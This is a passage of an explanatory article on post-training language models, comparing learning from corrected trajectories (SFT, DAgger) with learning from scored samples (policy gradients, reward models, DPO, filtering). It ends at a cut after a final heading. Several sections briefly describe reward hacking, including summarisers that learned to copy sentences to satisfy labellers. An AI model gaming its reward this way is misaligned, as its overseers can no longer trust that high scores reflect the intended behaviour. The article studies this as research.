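# What models learn from corrected trajectories compared with learning from scored samples

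## How does a correction or a score become a training signal?

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by assigning a probability to every possible next token. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, which is called pretraining. They then adjust its behaviour in post-training, much of which depends on feedback about the model's own output. This feedback comes from a critic, which is a person, model or program that judges or changes what the model produced. The model being trained is called the student.

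A critic can replace some or all of a model's output, which produces a corrected trajectory. A trajectory is a whole sequence of tokens or actions. A critic can also leave the output unchanged and give it a number or a rank, which makes it a scored sample. A critic that supplies better text, better actions or token probabilities, not just a judgement, is a teacher. Developers use both kinds of feedback, often on the same model. It is much less clear whether each kind passes on the critic's values or only the changes the critic happened to make.

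### One email, edited and graded

Suppose a student drafts an email to a supplier: "Thank you for your message. Your failure to deliver on time is unacceptable. Please confirm a new date." An editor keeps the first and last sentences and replaces the middle one with "The parts are a week late and we need them by Friday." A grader gives the same draft 4 out of 10 without changing it.

The edit provides a better text and shows where the draft went wrong, but it doesn't explain why the editor made the change. The editor may have disliked the tone, wanted the deadline in writing, or worried about accusing a supplier who was not at fault, and each of these reasons calls for something different in the next email. The edit also doesn't show how serious the fault was, since preventing a lawsuit and tidying a phrase can each take one changed sentence.

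A grade of 4 is low, but it applies to all eighteen words at once and doesn't distinguish the accusation from the thanks. It also gives no indication of what a draft worth 9 would look like.

### Imitating the edit, weighting the draft

The simplest way to train on the edited email is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability that the student gives to each token of a supplied text. For a prompt $x$ and a target text $y$, the developer minimises

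$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student with parameters $\theta$, and $y_{<t}$ is the prefix, the part of the text that comes before token $t$. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, describe training methods by a gradient coefficient, the multiplier on each token's push, and for SFT that coefficient is always 1. Ten of the twenty-two words in the edited email are the student's own. Unless the developer masks them out, SFT reinforces them exactly as it reinforces the editor's twelve, as if the editor had kept them because they were good.

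The strength of each push still varies, but it depends on the student's probabilities, not on how serious the mistake was. If the student gave the target token probability $p$, the push on that token's raw output value is $1 - p$. A token at 0.9 gets a push of 0.1, and a token at 0.01 gets 0.99. An editor's unusual phrasing can therefore change the student more than a correction that uses ordinary words to fix a dangerous mistake.

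A grade supplies no target text, so training has to work with the draft itself. The standard tool is the policy gradient, the basic update rule of reinforcement learning (RL) for language models:

$$\Delta\theta \propto A(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $s$ is the context and $a$ is the action, which can be one token or the whole email. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert explains the rule as a product of two parts. The gradient is the direction in parameter space that makes the action more likely, and the multiplier measures how good the action was. The direction therefore comes from the student's own draft, and the grader determines only the sign and size of the multiplier.

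The multiplier $A$ is the advantage, which is the score minus a baseline. A common baseline is the average score of the student's other attempts at the same prompt. If a draft scores 4 and three other drafts score 1, 2 and 3, the baseline is 2, the advantage is +2, and training makes the 4-point draft more likely. If the other drafts score 6, 7 and 8, the baseline is 7, the advantage is −3, and training makes the same draft less likely.

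Simple versions of the method apply one advantage to every token, so a poor grade makes the thanks less likely along with the accusation. Averaging over many drafts partly corrects this, because an opening line that appears equally often in good and bad drafts is pushed up and down by roughly equal amounts. More elaborate algorithms train an extra model to estimate the value of each token separately. But the grade itself does not show where the fault is. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a research post from an AI company, describes a student model that wrongly answers 21 to an arithmetic problem. Training makes that whole solution less likely without identifying whether the error was in the order of operations or in the arithmetic. A negative advantage also doesn't specify which other text should gain the probability that the draft loses.

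The policy gradient is a form of reward-weighted learning, which covers any method that raises or lowers the probability of sampled outputs according to their scores.

### Scores from comparisons

People are not good at giving grades like 4 out of 10 consistently. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that, in early experiments, labellers struggled to make fine distinctions when giving absolute scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores on synthetic tasks. The researchers therefore had labellers pick the best of four texts. These choices were still noisy, and on two of the tasks the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

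A reward model turns such choices back into numbers. It is usually a language model with an added output layer that produces a single score, $r_\phi(x,y)$, for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the usual loss for a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$:

$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

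The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the data, and $\sigma$ converts the gap between the two scores into a probability. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to one prompt doesn't change this probability, because the gap stays the same. A reward model trained this way therefore has no fixed zero, and the meaning of a score again depends on the scores it is compared with.

Once trained, the reward model can grade fresh drafts without a person. It is reliable only on text that resembles what the labellers compared, and a student under training can drift away from such text towards outputs that score well for no good reason. This is reward hacking: gaining a high score in a way the critic did not intend. The common guard is a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

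$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the student from before RL. The divergence is zero when the two models match and grows as the student assigns more probability to text that is improbable under the reference. Training then maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the student closer to the reference. In the experiments by Ziegler and colleagues, labellers were asked to judge only style, so the penalty also served to keep the writing coherent. The penalty has become less common in RL on reasoning tasks, where a program can check the final answer, and Lambert notes that many such systems are trained without it.

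*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, combined these methods in one pipeline, with SFT first, then a reward model, then PPO. PPO is a policy-gradient algorithm that limits how much each update can change the student. Labellers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

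Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result: the policy that best solves the KL-penalised problem is the reference model's distribution, reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Turning that equation around gives the reward as $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The extra term cancels in the gap between two answers, which leaves a loss in the student's own probabilities:

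$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(m_w - m_l)\big], \qquad m_i = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)\big)$$

Here $m_w$ and $m_l$ are the rewards that the student's own probabilities imply for the preferred and the rejected answer. Each step pushes up the probability of the preferred answer and pushes down that of the rejected one, and pairs that the student currently ranks in the wrong order count for more.

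DPO usually trains on pairs of answers written by a model, but an edited email and its original draft also form a pair. Both versions open with the same thanks, so those tokens contribute equally to both sides and drop out of the loss. The loss therefore depends on the accusation, the sentence that replaced it, and any difference the change makes to the probability of the closing line. SFT, by contrast, has no term for the rejected sentence. The pair records which version the editor preferred but not by how much, so DPO still has no measure of how serious the fault was.

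### On-policy and off-policy data

The kind of feedback a student gets is separate from whose text it trains on. The two are easy to confuse because SFT often uses text from other sources and RL often uses the student's own. On-policy data is text or actions from the current student, while off-policy data comes from any other source, including a teacher, a human writer or an older version of the student.

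Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, organise their survey mainly around the division between off-policy and on-policy data. Off-policy data can expose the student to behaviour it would not yet reliably produce, while on-policy data improves its behaviour in the situations it gets into. They separate this division from the older RL distinction between offline learning, which uses a fixed dataset, and online learning, which gathers new interactions during training. Even if an earlier copy of the student wrote every answer in a fixed DPO dataset, the data stops being strictly on-policy as soon as the first update changes the student.

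In the edited email, the student wrote the opening, and the editor wrote a new middle sentence to follow it. The student also wrote the closing line, but that line now follows text the student did not write. Training on the closing line teaches the student to continue from a context it might never reach on its own. This gap between the situations in training and those the student's own behaviour leads to is called distribution shift.

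### One objective for four methods

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, write imitation, correction and scoring as versions of a single objective. Leaving out an optional penalty term, it is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim p_s,\; a \sim p_a(\cdot \mid s)}\left[\, w(s,a)\, \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\right]$$

The developer chooses a context distribution $p_s$, which determines the situations the student trains on, and a label distribution $p_a$, which determines whose action it trains on in each situation. The weight $w$ sets whether training raises or lowers the probability of that action, and how strongly. Each update treats all three as fixed data and changes only the log-probability.

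DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) is an older imitation learning algorithm. It lets the student act part of the time, asks the teacher what it would have done in every situation that comes up, and trains the student on those answers. In on-policy distillation, the student writes everything, and the teacher's token probabilities are the training signal. In the table, $\pi_T$ is the teacher.

| Method | Contexts from | Actions from | Weight |
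|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation (SFT) | Teacher | Teacher | 1 |
| DAgger | A mixture of teacher and student, with the student's share growing | Teacher | 1 |
| Policy gradient | Student | Student | Advantage $A(s,a)$ |
| On-policy distillation | Student | Student | $\log \pi_T(a \mid s) - \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ |

In SFT and DAgger, the critic supplies the action column, and the weight is constant. In the policy gradient, the student supplies the actions, and the critic affects only the weight. On-policy distillation needs a teacher, but in this scheme the teacher acts as a very detailed grader, because the weight is positive wherever the teacher assigns the student's token a higher probability than the student did. The context column varies independently of the other two, so DAgger can pair a teacher's actions with situations the student created.

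DPO belongs to the same family, although it has no row in the table. Wang and colleagues show that its gradient puts a positive coefficient on every token of the preferred answer and a negative coefficient of equal size on every token of the rejected answer. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) separately derives one gradient formula that covers both SFT and RL, so the shared structure does not depend on one group's notation.

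Li and colleagues note that a common form does not make the algorithms identical, and at least one difference is easy to miss in the formula. A weight can only act on text that the student produces. If none of the student's drafts mentions a deadline, even well-judged grades cannot single out a draft that does, whereas an editor can add the deadline on the first day.

The two routes also differ in how much information they supply. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* estimates that supervised text supplies information in proportion to its number of tokens, while a policy-gradient episode supplies a roughly constant amount regardless of its length. In one of its experiments, a model trained on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which comes to 320,000 bits at one bit per attempt. A small set of trainable weights should be able to store that much, and training about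 3 million added parameters did work as well as training all 8 billion in the model. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) treats this low rate of information as a puzzle, because RL succeeds even though a single reward can arrive after hundreds of thousands of tokens.

Part of the answer may be that the bit count measures how much information there is, not how relevant it is. The editor's twelve words hold far more information than a grade does, but most of it concerns parts, Friday and English word order. The grade's few bits all concern whether the critic approved.

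### Surface learning and value transfer

Surface learning means picking up the wording, format or local changes seen in corrections without the reason for them. A student that learns from the supplier email only to avoid the word "unacceptable" has learned at the surface. Value transfer means learning to act as the critic would want in situations unlike those the critic corrected or scored. If the editor's reason was that blame gets in the way of a practical request, a student that learned this would also write to a tenant who is behind on rent without reproach, stating the sum and the date. It might be impossible to tell the two students apart from further supplier emails.

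Scoring can be ambiguous in the same way, except that the model learns rewarded habits instead of copying edits. Ziegler and colleagues used 60,000 human comparisons to train models to summarise articles, and called the results "smart copiers". The models copied whole sentences from the article and skipped irrelevant material at the start. The researchers had asked labellers to penalise inaccuracy but had not asked them to penalise copying. The models may have learned to be accurate, since copying is an easy way to do that. But some labellers apparently checked for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy, so the models may instead have simply learned to copy.

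The comparisons cannot show whether the student learned the labellers' preference for accuracy or learned to copy, because either would produce the same summaries. A better test would be an article that makes a claim and later withdraws it. A student that had learned to prefer accuracy would report the withdrawal, while one that had learned to copy might well repeat the claim word for word. More ratings from the same labellers would not help much. Ziegler and colleagues warn that such ratings show how well a model fits the labellers' judgements, but not whether those judgements capture what the researchers care about.

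## Is expert iteration closer to correction or to scoring?

Expert iteration combines correction and scoring. The student trains by SFT on outputs better than its usual ones, as it would on an editor's corrections, but a search finds these outputs using only scores. Whether this is closer to correction or to scoring depends on how far the search can get from what the student would have produced anyway.

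### A teacher made from scores

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced expert iteration on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The student is a neural network that assigns each move a probability without looking ahead. The teacher is Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates thousands of games from the current position and increasingly concentrates on moves that have led to wins.

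In each round, the student plays against itself to produce positions. The search then picks a move for each position, and the student trains to imitate those moves. The improved student then guides the next search, which gives extra weight to moves the student assigns high probability. A search guided by the student won 97% of its games against the same search without a guide, whereas doubling the number of simulations gave the unguided search a win rate of only 56%.

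Anthony and colleagues point out that the version of the algorithm that keeps all its earlier data would be DAgger if the teacher never improved. In that respect, expert iteration in Hex is correction. But the teacher's search uses only the rules and the winner of each simulated game, so its corrections reflect no goal except winning. The search uses thousands of wins and losses to find a specific better move, which a single result could never identify.

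Unlike an ordinary edit, the search can also show how much a mistake matters. The researchers trained one network on the search's chosen move and another on the share of simulations that each move received. Both failed to predict the chosen move about 47% of the time, but the second network was about 50 points stronger on the Elo rating scale for players. When two moves are nearly as good as each other, their shares are similar, so training penalizes the second network only slightly for preferring the move the search didn't choose.

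Expert iteration learned faster and played better than REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, when both started from the same network. Later students comfortably beat the teachers from earlier rounds. The experiments used a small nine-by-nine board, but AlphaGo Zero, which was developed independently, reached state-of-the-art play in Go with the same method.

### When search means sampling

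Language-model versions of expert iteration mostly don't use tree search. In *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), a model writes out its reasoning and an answer for each question in a set with known answers. The researchers discard the attempts that end in a wrong answer, fine-tune the original model on the rest, and use the new model to write the next round of attempts.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) takes many samples per problem and usually runs for one round. *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023) gives an example in which RFT keeps several correct solutions to one problem that differ in the form and order of their equations. ReST (Reinforced Self-Training) filters samples by a score and can raise the passing score during training. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) simplified ReST to a pass-or-fail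 check and restarted from the base model in every round. They fit all these methods and expert iteration into one scheme, in which one step finds better outputs and the next imitates them. They note that expert iteration differs from their method by finding outputs through tree search instead of sampling.

That difference matters for the comparison with correction. Suppose the reward $r$ is 1 for an output that passes and 0 for one that fails. The gradient of the student's average reward, estimated from $N$ of its own samples, is

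$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\, r_i = 1} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

Filtered imitation is reward-weighted learning in which samples that pass have a weight of 1 and samples that fail have a weight of 0. Because the failed samples' gradients are multiplied by zero, the total gradient is the SFT gradient on the passing samples, up to a constant factor. The model therefore gets no negative examples.

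The match is exact only at the first step, because the student then changes while the samples stay the same. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, describe what happens next. If an older policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ wrote the samples, the inequality $u \geq 1 + \log u$ gives

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\, r(x,y)\right] \geq \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(1 + \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right) r(x,y)\right]$$

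The right-hand side, without its constant terms, is the SFT objective on the kept samples. SFT on filtered data therefore maximises a lower bound on the RL objective, and the bound loosens as the student moves away from the policy that generated the data. If training makes a good output ten times as likely, that output has a weight of 10 in the RL objective but only 3.3 in the bound.

In a toy problem with two levers, the left lever gives a reward half the time and the right lever always does, so the best policy is always to pull right. Suppose the old policy pulls each lever equally often. Filtering then keeps two right pulls for every left pull, and a student that imitates the kept pulls perfectly goes right two-thirds of the time. A second round of sampling and filtering raises this to four-fifths, and a third to eight-ninths. Each further improvement requires fresh samples from the latest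 policy.

Results on real problems mostly agree. On competition mathematics, Singh and colleagues reached 41.9% after three rounds, compared with 40.3% after one round with three times as many solutions per problem. Chance could produce a gap of 1.6 points. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), one RFT recipe scored 42.9% on hard problems with one random seed and 37.0% with another. On a smaller set of programming problems, a second round made Singh and colleagues' model worse, probably because it had overfitted.

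Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by giving more weight to kept samples that the student has become more likely to produce, and report 66.7% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. The gains look smaller in *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025), which compares the reweighting with a method it proposes. There the reweighting raised the average over five mathematics benchmarks from 30.28 to 31.86, and with one small model it did worse than plain SFT on one benchmark. The looseness of the bound may therefore not be the main limit on filtering.

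### Outputs the student would rarely write

A more serious limit is that filtering, like any use of scores, can act only on outputs the student produces. In the average update, each output is weighted by how likely the student is to produce it. If the student would write a good email once in a million drafts, that email contributes about a millionth of what it would if an editor supplied it as a correction.

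*GFT* (2026) expresses this difference as a formula. SFT on a supplied text $y^*$ is equivalent to a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for reproducing $y^*$ exactly, 0 for anything else, and an extra weight of $1/\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$. The weight exactly cancels the student's low probability of sampling $y^*$. Training on the student's own filtered samples doesn't apply this weight.

Tree search in Hex is closer to correction, because it can build a strong sequence of moves that the network would rarely choose, and the network then trains on that sequence at full weight. Some language-model methods also do more than sample. *ReST-MCTS* (2024) uses a tree search guided by a model that scores intermediate steps, and it did better than other self-training methods on mathematics. *Re-ReST* (2024) adds a reflector, a model that helps produce better training samples, though it needs reliable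 feedback on whether an attempt succeeded.

STaR also includes a method that falls between correction and scoring. Plain filtering stalls when the student cannot solve any new problems, because failed problems provide no training text. For these problems, Zelikman and colleagues add the correct answer to the prompt as a hint and ask the student for reasoning that leads to it. They then remove the hint and train on the reasoning as if the student had produced it unaided. The student still writes the reasoning, but the critic's answer lets it sample from a distribution it could not reach without help. After one round with hints, accuracy on adding two-digit numbers rose from below 1% to 32%. Hints also raised accuracy on a test of common-sense questions from 68.8% to 72.5%, but on grade-school mathematics only from 10.1% to 10.7%.

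In preliminary tests by Singh and colleagues, hints led to many more solutions with a correct answer but incorrect reasoning. Even without hints, some of these solutions pass the filter, since a guess on a five-choice question is right about 20% of the time. In some of STaR's correct answers, the model only asserted that its choice had the property the question asked about. SFT then trains the model to imitate the whole text, including the empty argument. This is a form of surface learning, even though the student wrote it all without edits from the critic.

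### Four drafts, three updates

Filtering is the crudest way to turn scores into weights. A more general method starts from the KL-penalised objective, with the student's old policy as the reference. For one prompt, the objective can be rearranged as

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{old}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

$$\text{where} \quad \pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

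$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one and does not depend on $\pi$. The last divergence is smallest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so the best policy is $\pi^*$, the same reweighted distribution from which DPO starts. To approach it, a developer samples from the old policy, weights each sample by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and runs SFT with those weights. *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (2019) derives this procedure for RL in general. It belongs to a family called reward-weighted regression. The original form of reward-weighted regression uses the return itself as the weight, according to *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (2021).

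Suppose the student writes four drafts of the supplier email, and a grader scores them 1, 0.5, 0 and 0. The table gives the weight of each draft under filtering that keeps only the top-scoring draft, under exponential weighting with $\beta = 0.5$, and under a policy gradient that subtracts the average score of 0.375.

| Score | Filtering | Exponential weight | Mean-centred advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
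| 1 | 1 | 0.61 | +0.625 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.22 | +0.125 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.08 | −0.375 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.08 | −0.375 |

Filtering discards the two bad drafts, so their probability falls only indirectly, as the best draft's probability rises. It treats the half-good draft the same way.

Exponential weighting uses all four drafts, but it weakly imitates the bad ones. If these were the only emails the student could write, and each started with a probability of 0.25, fitting the weights would lower the probability of each bad draft to 0.08. In practice, countless other emails are possible and each draft starts with a tiny probability, so fitting these four closely would raise the probability of even the bad ones. More samples correct this on average, because failures make up half of the drafts but receive only 17% of the weight. A smaller $\beta$ also helps. At $\beta = 0.1$, the best draft gets more than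 99% of the weight, which is nearly the same as filtering.

Only the mean-centred policy gradient directly lowers the probability of bad drafts. Subtracting the average reward before taking the exponential would not do this, because it multiplies every weight by the same factor. As *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes, that factor is absorbed into the normalizing constant $Z$.

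### What failures add

Training on failures may damage a student's other abilities. The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so a student that keeps training on the same bad draft can keep reducing its objective by making the draft ever less likely. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes removing negative examples as a simple way to avoid such a collapse. Without those examples, the student stays closer to the policy that wrote its training data, so it can make less progress before it needs new samples.

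In theory, including failures should not change the direction of the average update, because for any one problem, making correct answers more likely is the same as making wrong answers less likely. With unlimited fresh samples at every step, a model trained only to make its successes more likely would move in the same direction as one trained only to make its failures less likely. Real training uses a handful of samples and often takes several steps on them, and under these conditions the two methods can differ a great deal.

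Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* by training a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on 7,500 problems, with eight attempts at each. One version learned only from correct attempts and another only from incorrect ones. The table shows the percentage of test problems each version solved in a single attempt and the percentage it solved at least once in 256 attempts.

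| Training | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2 | 96.9 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 91.2 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 96.9 |
| Both, with PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 |
| Both, with successes at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 |

The model trained only on incorrect answers did slightly better on a single attempt than the one trained only on correct answers, and it kept the base model's full range of solutions. Zhu and colleagues explain this by how training changes token probabilities. Rewarding a token takes probability from every alternative, including tokens that would have begun another valid solution, whereas penalising a token passes its probability to the alternatives in proportion to how likely they already were. Training on failures also stops once the model no longer fails, but training on successes continues on problems it has already mastered, so whichever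 correct solutions happen to come up crowd out the others.

This depends on the student having good alternatives to fall back on. The researchers used Qwen models, which already had strong mathematical abilities.

Later work partly supports these results. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) also finds that successes sharpen correct reasoning while failures encourage exploration, but concludes that training needs both. Its experiments cover only text-based reasoning. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) examined the wrong answers that RFT discards and found that harder problems produced more varied errors. Filtering out wrong answers therefore loses the most varied information on the problems where the student most needs help.

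Failures can also be more reliable feedback than successes. A failed test proves that a program has a fault, but a faulty program may pass simply because no test checks for the fault. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes a method for critics that can reliably reject answers but not approve them. Its penalty fades once a rejected answer is sufficiently less likely under the trained model than under the reference model, which limits the runaway effect of negative examples.

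### Sharpening or new abilities

A model that solves more problems on its first attempt, but no more in 256 attempts, has become more reliable without expanding the range of problems it can solve. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work that found this pattern in RL-trained models and concluded that training mainly shifts probability towards solutions the base model could already find. Their success-only model fits that account, since it did worse than the base model when given more than eight attempts per problem.

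Filtering does not always narrow a model in this way. After training on successes alone, the largest model Singh and colleagues tested did better than its base model at every number of attempts they measured. They kept at most ten solutions per problem and restarted from the base model in every round, which may have preserved variety. They also used a different model from the other study, so we cannot tell which of these choices mattered.

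A single round tends to sharpen because the formula for $\pi^*$ multiplies the old probabilities, so an output that was almost impossible stays almost impossible unless its score is enormous relative to $\beta$. Repeated rounds can go further, because a network that learns to solve easy problems also becomes more likely to solve slightly harder ones, and those new solutions can then pass the filter. STaR's addition experiment showed this pattern. Before training, the model solved fewer than 1% of two-digit sums. Without hints, it generally struggled with sums of a given length until it had learned those one digit shorter. With hints, and after training on longer sums, it also solved many nine- and ten-digit sums, although it had seen none of that length in training.

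Developers now often filter trajectories first and use RL afterwards. *CUA-Master* (2026) trains computer-use agents through repeated rounds of SFT on trajectories that pass a check. Each round adds to the data from earlier rounds, as in DAgger, but restarts training from the same base model. When progress levels off, training switches to RL, where programs score the agent's attempts at tasks on real computer systems.

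## Why does it matter whose mistakes are corrected?

An agent that drives a car or repairs software makes dozens of decisions in a row, and each one changes the situation it faces next. Each mistake a student model makes can therefore take it further from the situations in its training examples, a problem called distribution shift. A teacher who corrects those mistakes shows the student how to act in situations that good examples may leave out, however many there are.

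### How one mistake becomes many

Plain SFT on a teacher's trajectories is known as behaviour cloning. Suppose a task takes $T$ steps, each step has a loss between 0 and 1, and $J(\pi)$ is the expected total loss when policy $\pi$ does the whole task. In the situations that the teacher's own behaviour leads to, the cloned student disagrees with the teacher at a fraction $\varepsilon$ of steps.

Until the first disagreement, student and teacher follow the same path, so this error rate still applies. If $\varepsilon_t$ is the rate at step $t$, the chance that the first disagreement comes at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_t$. From then on the training data may offer no guidance, and in the worst case the student loses one unit at that step and at every step that remains. Adding this up gives

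$$J(\pi_\theta) - J(\pi_{\text{teacher}}) \;\leq\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\,(T - t + 1) \;\leq\; T \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t \;=\; T^2 \varepsilon$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 50$, the bound is 2.5. Fifty independent decisions with the same error rate would give a total of only $50 \times 0.001 = 0.05$. The total reaches 2.5 if all the errors fall on the first step, so that the student gets that step wrong 5% of the time and then loses all 50 steps. If the errors are spread evenly over the steps, the sum in the middle is about 1.3.

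Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that some problems do behave this badly. In one example they cite, a student learns to predict each item in a sequence from the correct previous item, but must later rely on its own previous prediction. With the numbers above, their formula gives about 1.2 expected mistakes instead of 0.05.

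### Asking the teacher about the student's situations

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger to deal with this. It works as follows:

1. The teacher performs the task, and the developer records each situation and the teacher's action in it.
2. The student trains on these records by ordinary supervised learning.
3. The student performs the task. The teacher can still take some of the actions, with a probability that shrinks towards zero over the rounds.
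4. For every situation that came up, the teacher states what it would have done, even where the student did something else.
5. The developer adds these answers to all the earlier data, trains a new student on the whole collection, and returns to step 3.
6. After a set number of rounds, the developer keeps the student that performs best in validation.

The benefit depends on whether the teacher could recover from the student's mistakes. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the total future cost of taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and then letting the teacher finish. Imagine a hybrid in which the student takes the first few steps and the teacher does the rest. Each time the student takes over one more step, only one action changes. If the student agrees with the teacher there, the cost stays the same, and if not, it rises by at most some amount $u$. Going from all teacher to all student takes $T$ such changes,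 so

$$J(\pi_\theta) - J(\pi_{\text{teacher}}) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_\theta}\big[Q(s, \pi_\theta(s)) - Q(s, \pi_{\text{teacher}}(s))\big] \;\leq\; u\,T\,\varepsilon'$$

where the average at step $t$ is over the situations the student reaches at that step. If the teacher can repair any single mistake at a cost of 1, and $\varepsilon' = 0.001$, the bound is 0.05. If a mistake can ruin the whole task, $u$ can be as large as 50 and the bound returns to 2.5. A student that drafts an accusing email can still revise it, but once the email has gone to the supplier, even the best teacher can only limit the damage.

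Unlike $\varepsilon$, the new error rate $\varepsilon'$ measures disagreement in the student's own situations. A low $\varepsilon'$ is harder to get, because each round of training changes the student and therefore the situations it reaches. Ross and colleagues handle this with a result from online learning. Retraining on all the data so far is a no-regret method, meaning its average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. On average, the students therefore do about as well in their own situations as that policy does on all the collected data, and at least one student must do at least as well as the average. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which has a single lowest point. Neural network losses generally aren't strongly convex, so for them the guarantee is only a guide.

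In an experiment with a kart-racing game, a person supplied the steering labels for a simple linear student. Extra laps by the person did not help the student trained by cloning, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries. With the labels DAgger adds, the student stopped falling off the track altogether after 15 rounds of one lap each.

In *Super Mario Bros.*, the teacher was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. A student trained to copy it often got stuck against obstacles, and its training data had no examples of how to get free. DAgger ran the student and added the planner's choice of action in those stuck positions to the training data. The gain was smaller in handwriting recognition, where the previous letter was the only earlier output used in each prediction. Accuracy there rose from 83.6% to 85.5% of letters.

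These labels leave the student with fewer unfamiliar situations, but they don't make it any better at working out what the teacher would want in a new one. DAgger can therefore produce a student that behaves well on its own without any value transfer, provided that the teacher has seen the kinds of trouble the student gets into.

### Which mistakes matter most

DAgger counts every disagreement with the teacher equally. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, illustrate the danger with a student that learns to drive near a cliff. Once the student drives off the cliff, the teacher's advice is to keep going straight, which is very easy to imitate. A method that only rewards agreement could therefore settle on driving off the cliff.

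Their alternative, AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), measures the penalty that follows from each action. The student performs the task up to a random moment and tries an action, then the teacher finishes the task. The developer records the total penalty from the tried action onward. Over many such trials, the student learns to choose the actions that lead to the lowest totals. Driving off the cliff now gets a very high penalty, because the teacher can't recover from it.

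AggreVaTe scores the student's action by having the teacher continue the task from there. The score shows how serious a mistake is, which neither an edit nor a DAgger label does. The method requires someone to define a cost function and the teacher to finish the task each time.

The scores also rest on the assumption that the driver is as good as the teacher. Ross and Bagnell describe two routes to a goal: a short, narrow road between cliffs and a longer, safe road. A skilled teacher gets there sooner by the narrow road, so that road scores better. A student that cannot drive that well will eventually fall, even though it could have managed the safe route. Advice from a much stronger teacher can therefore be bad for the student even when it is correct.

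### When plain cloning is enough

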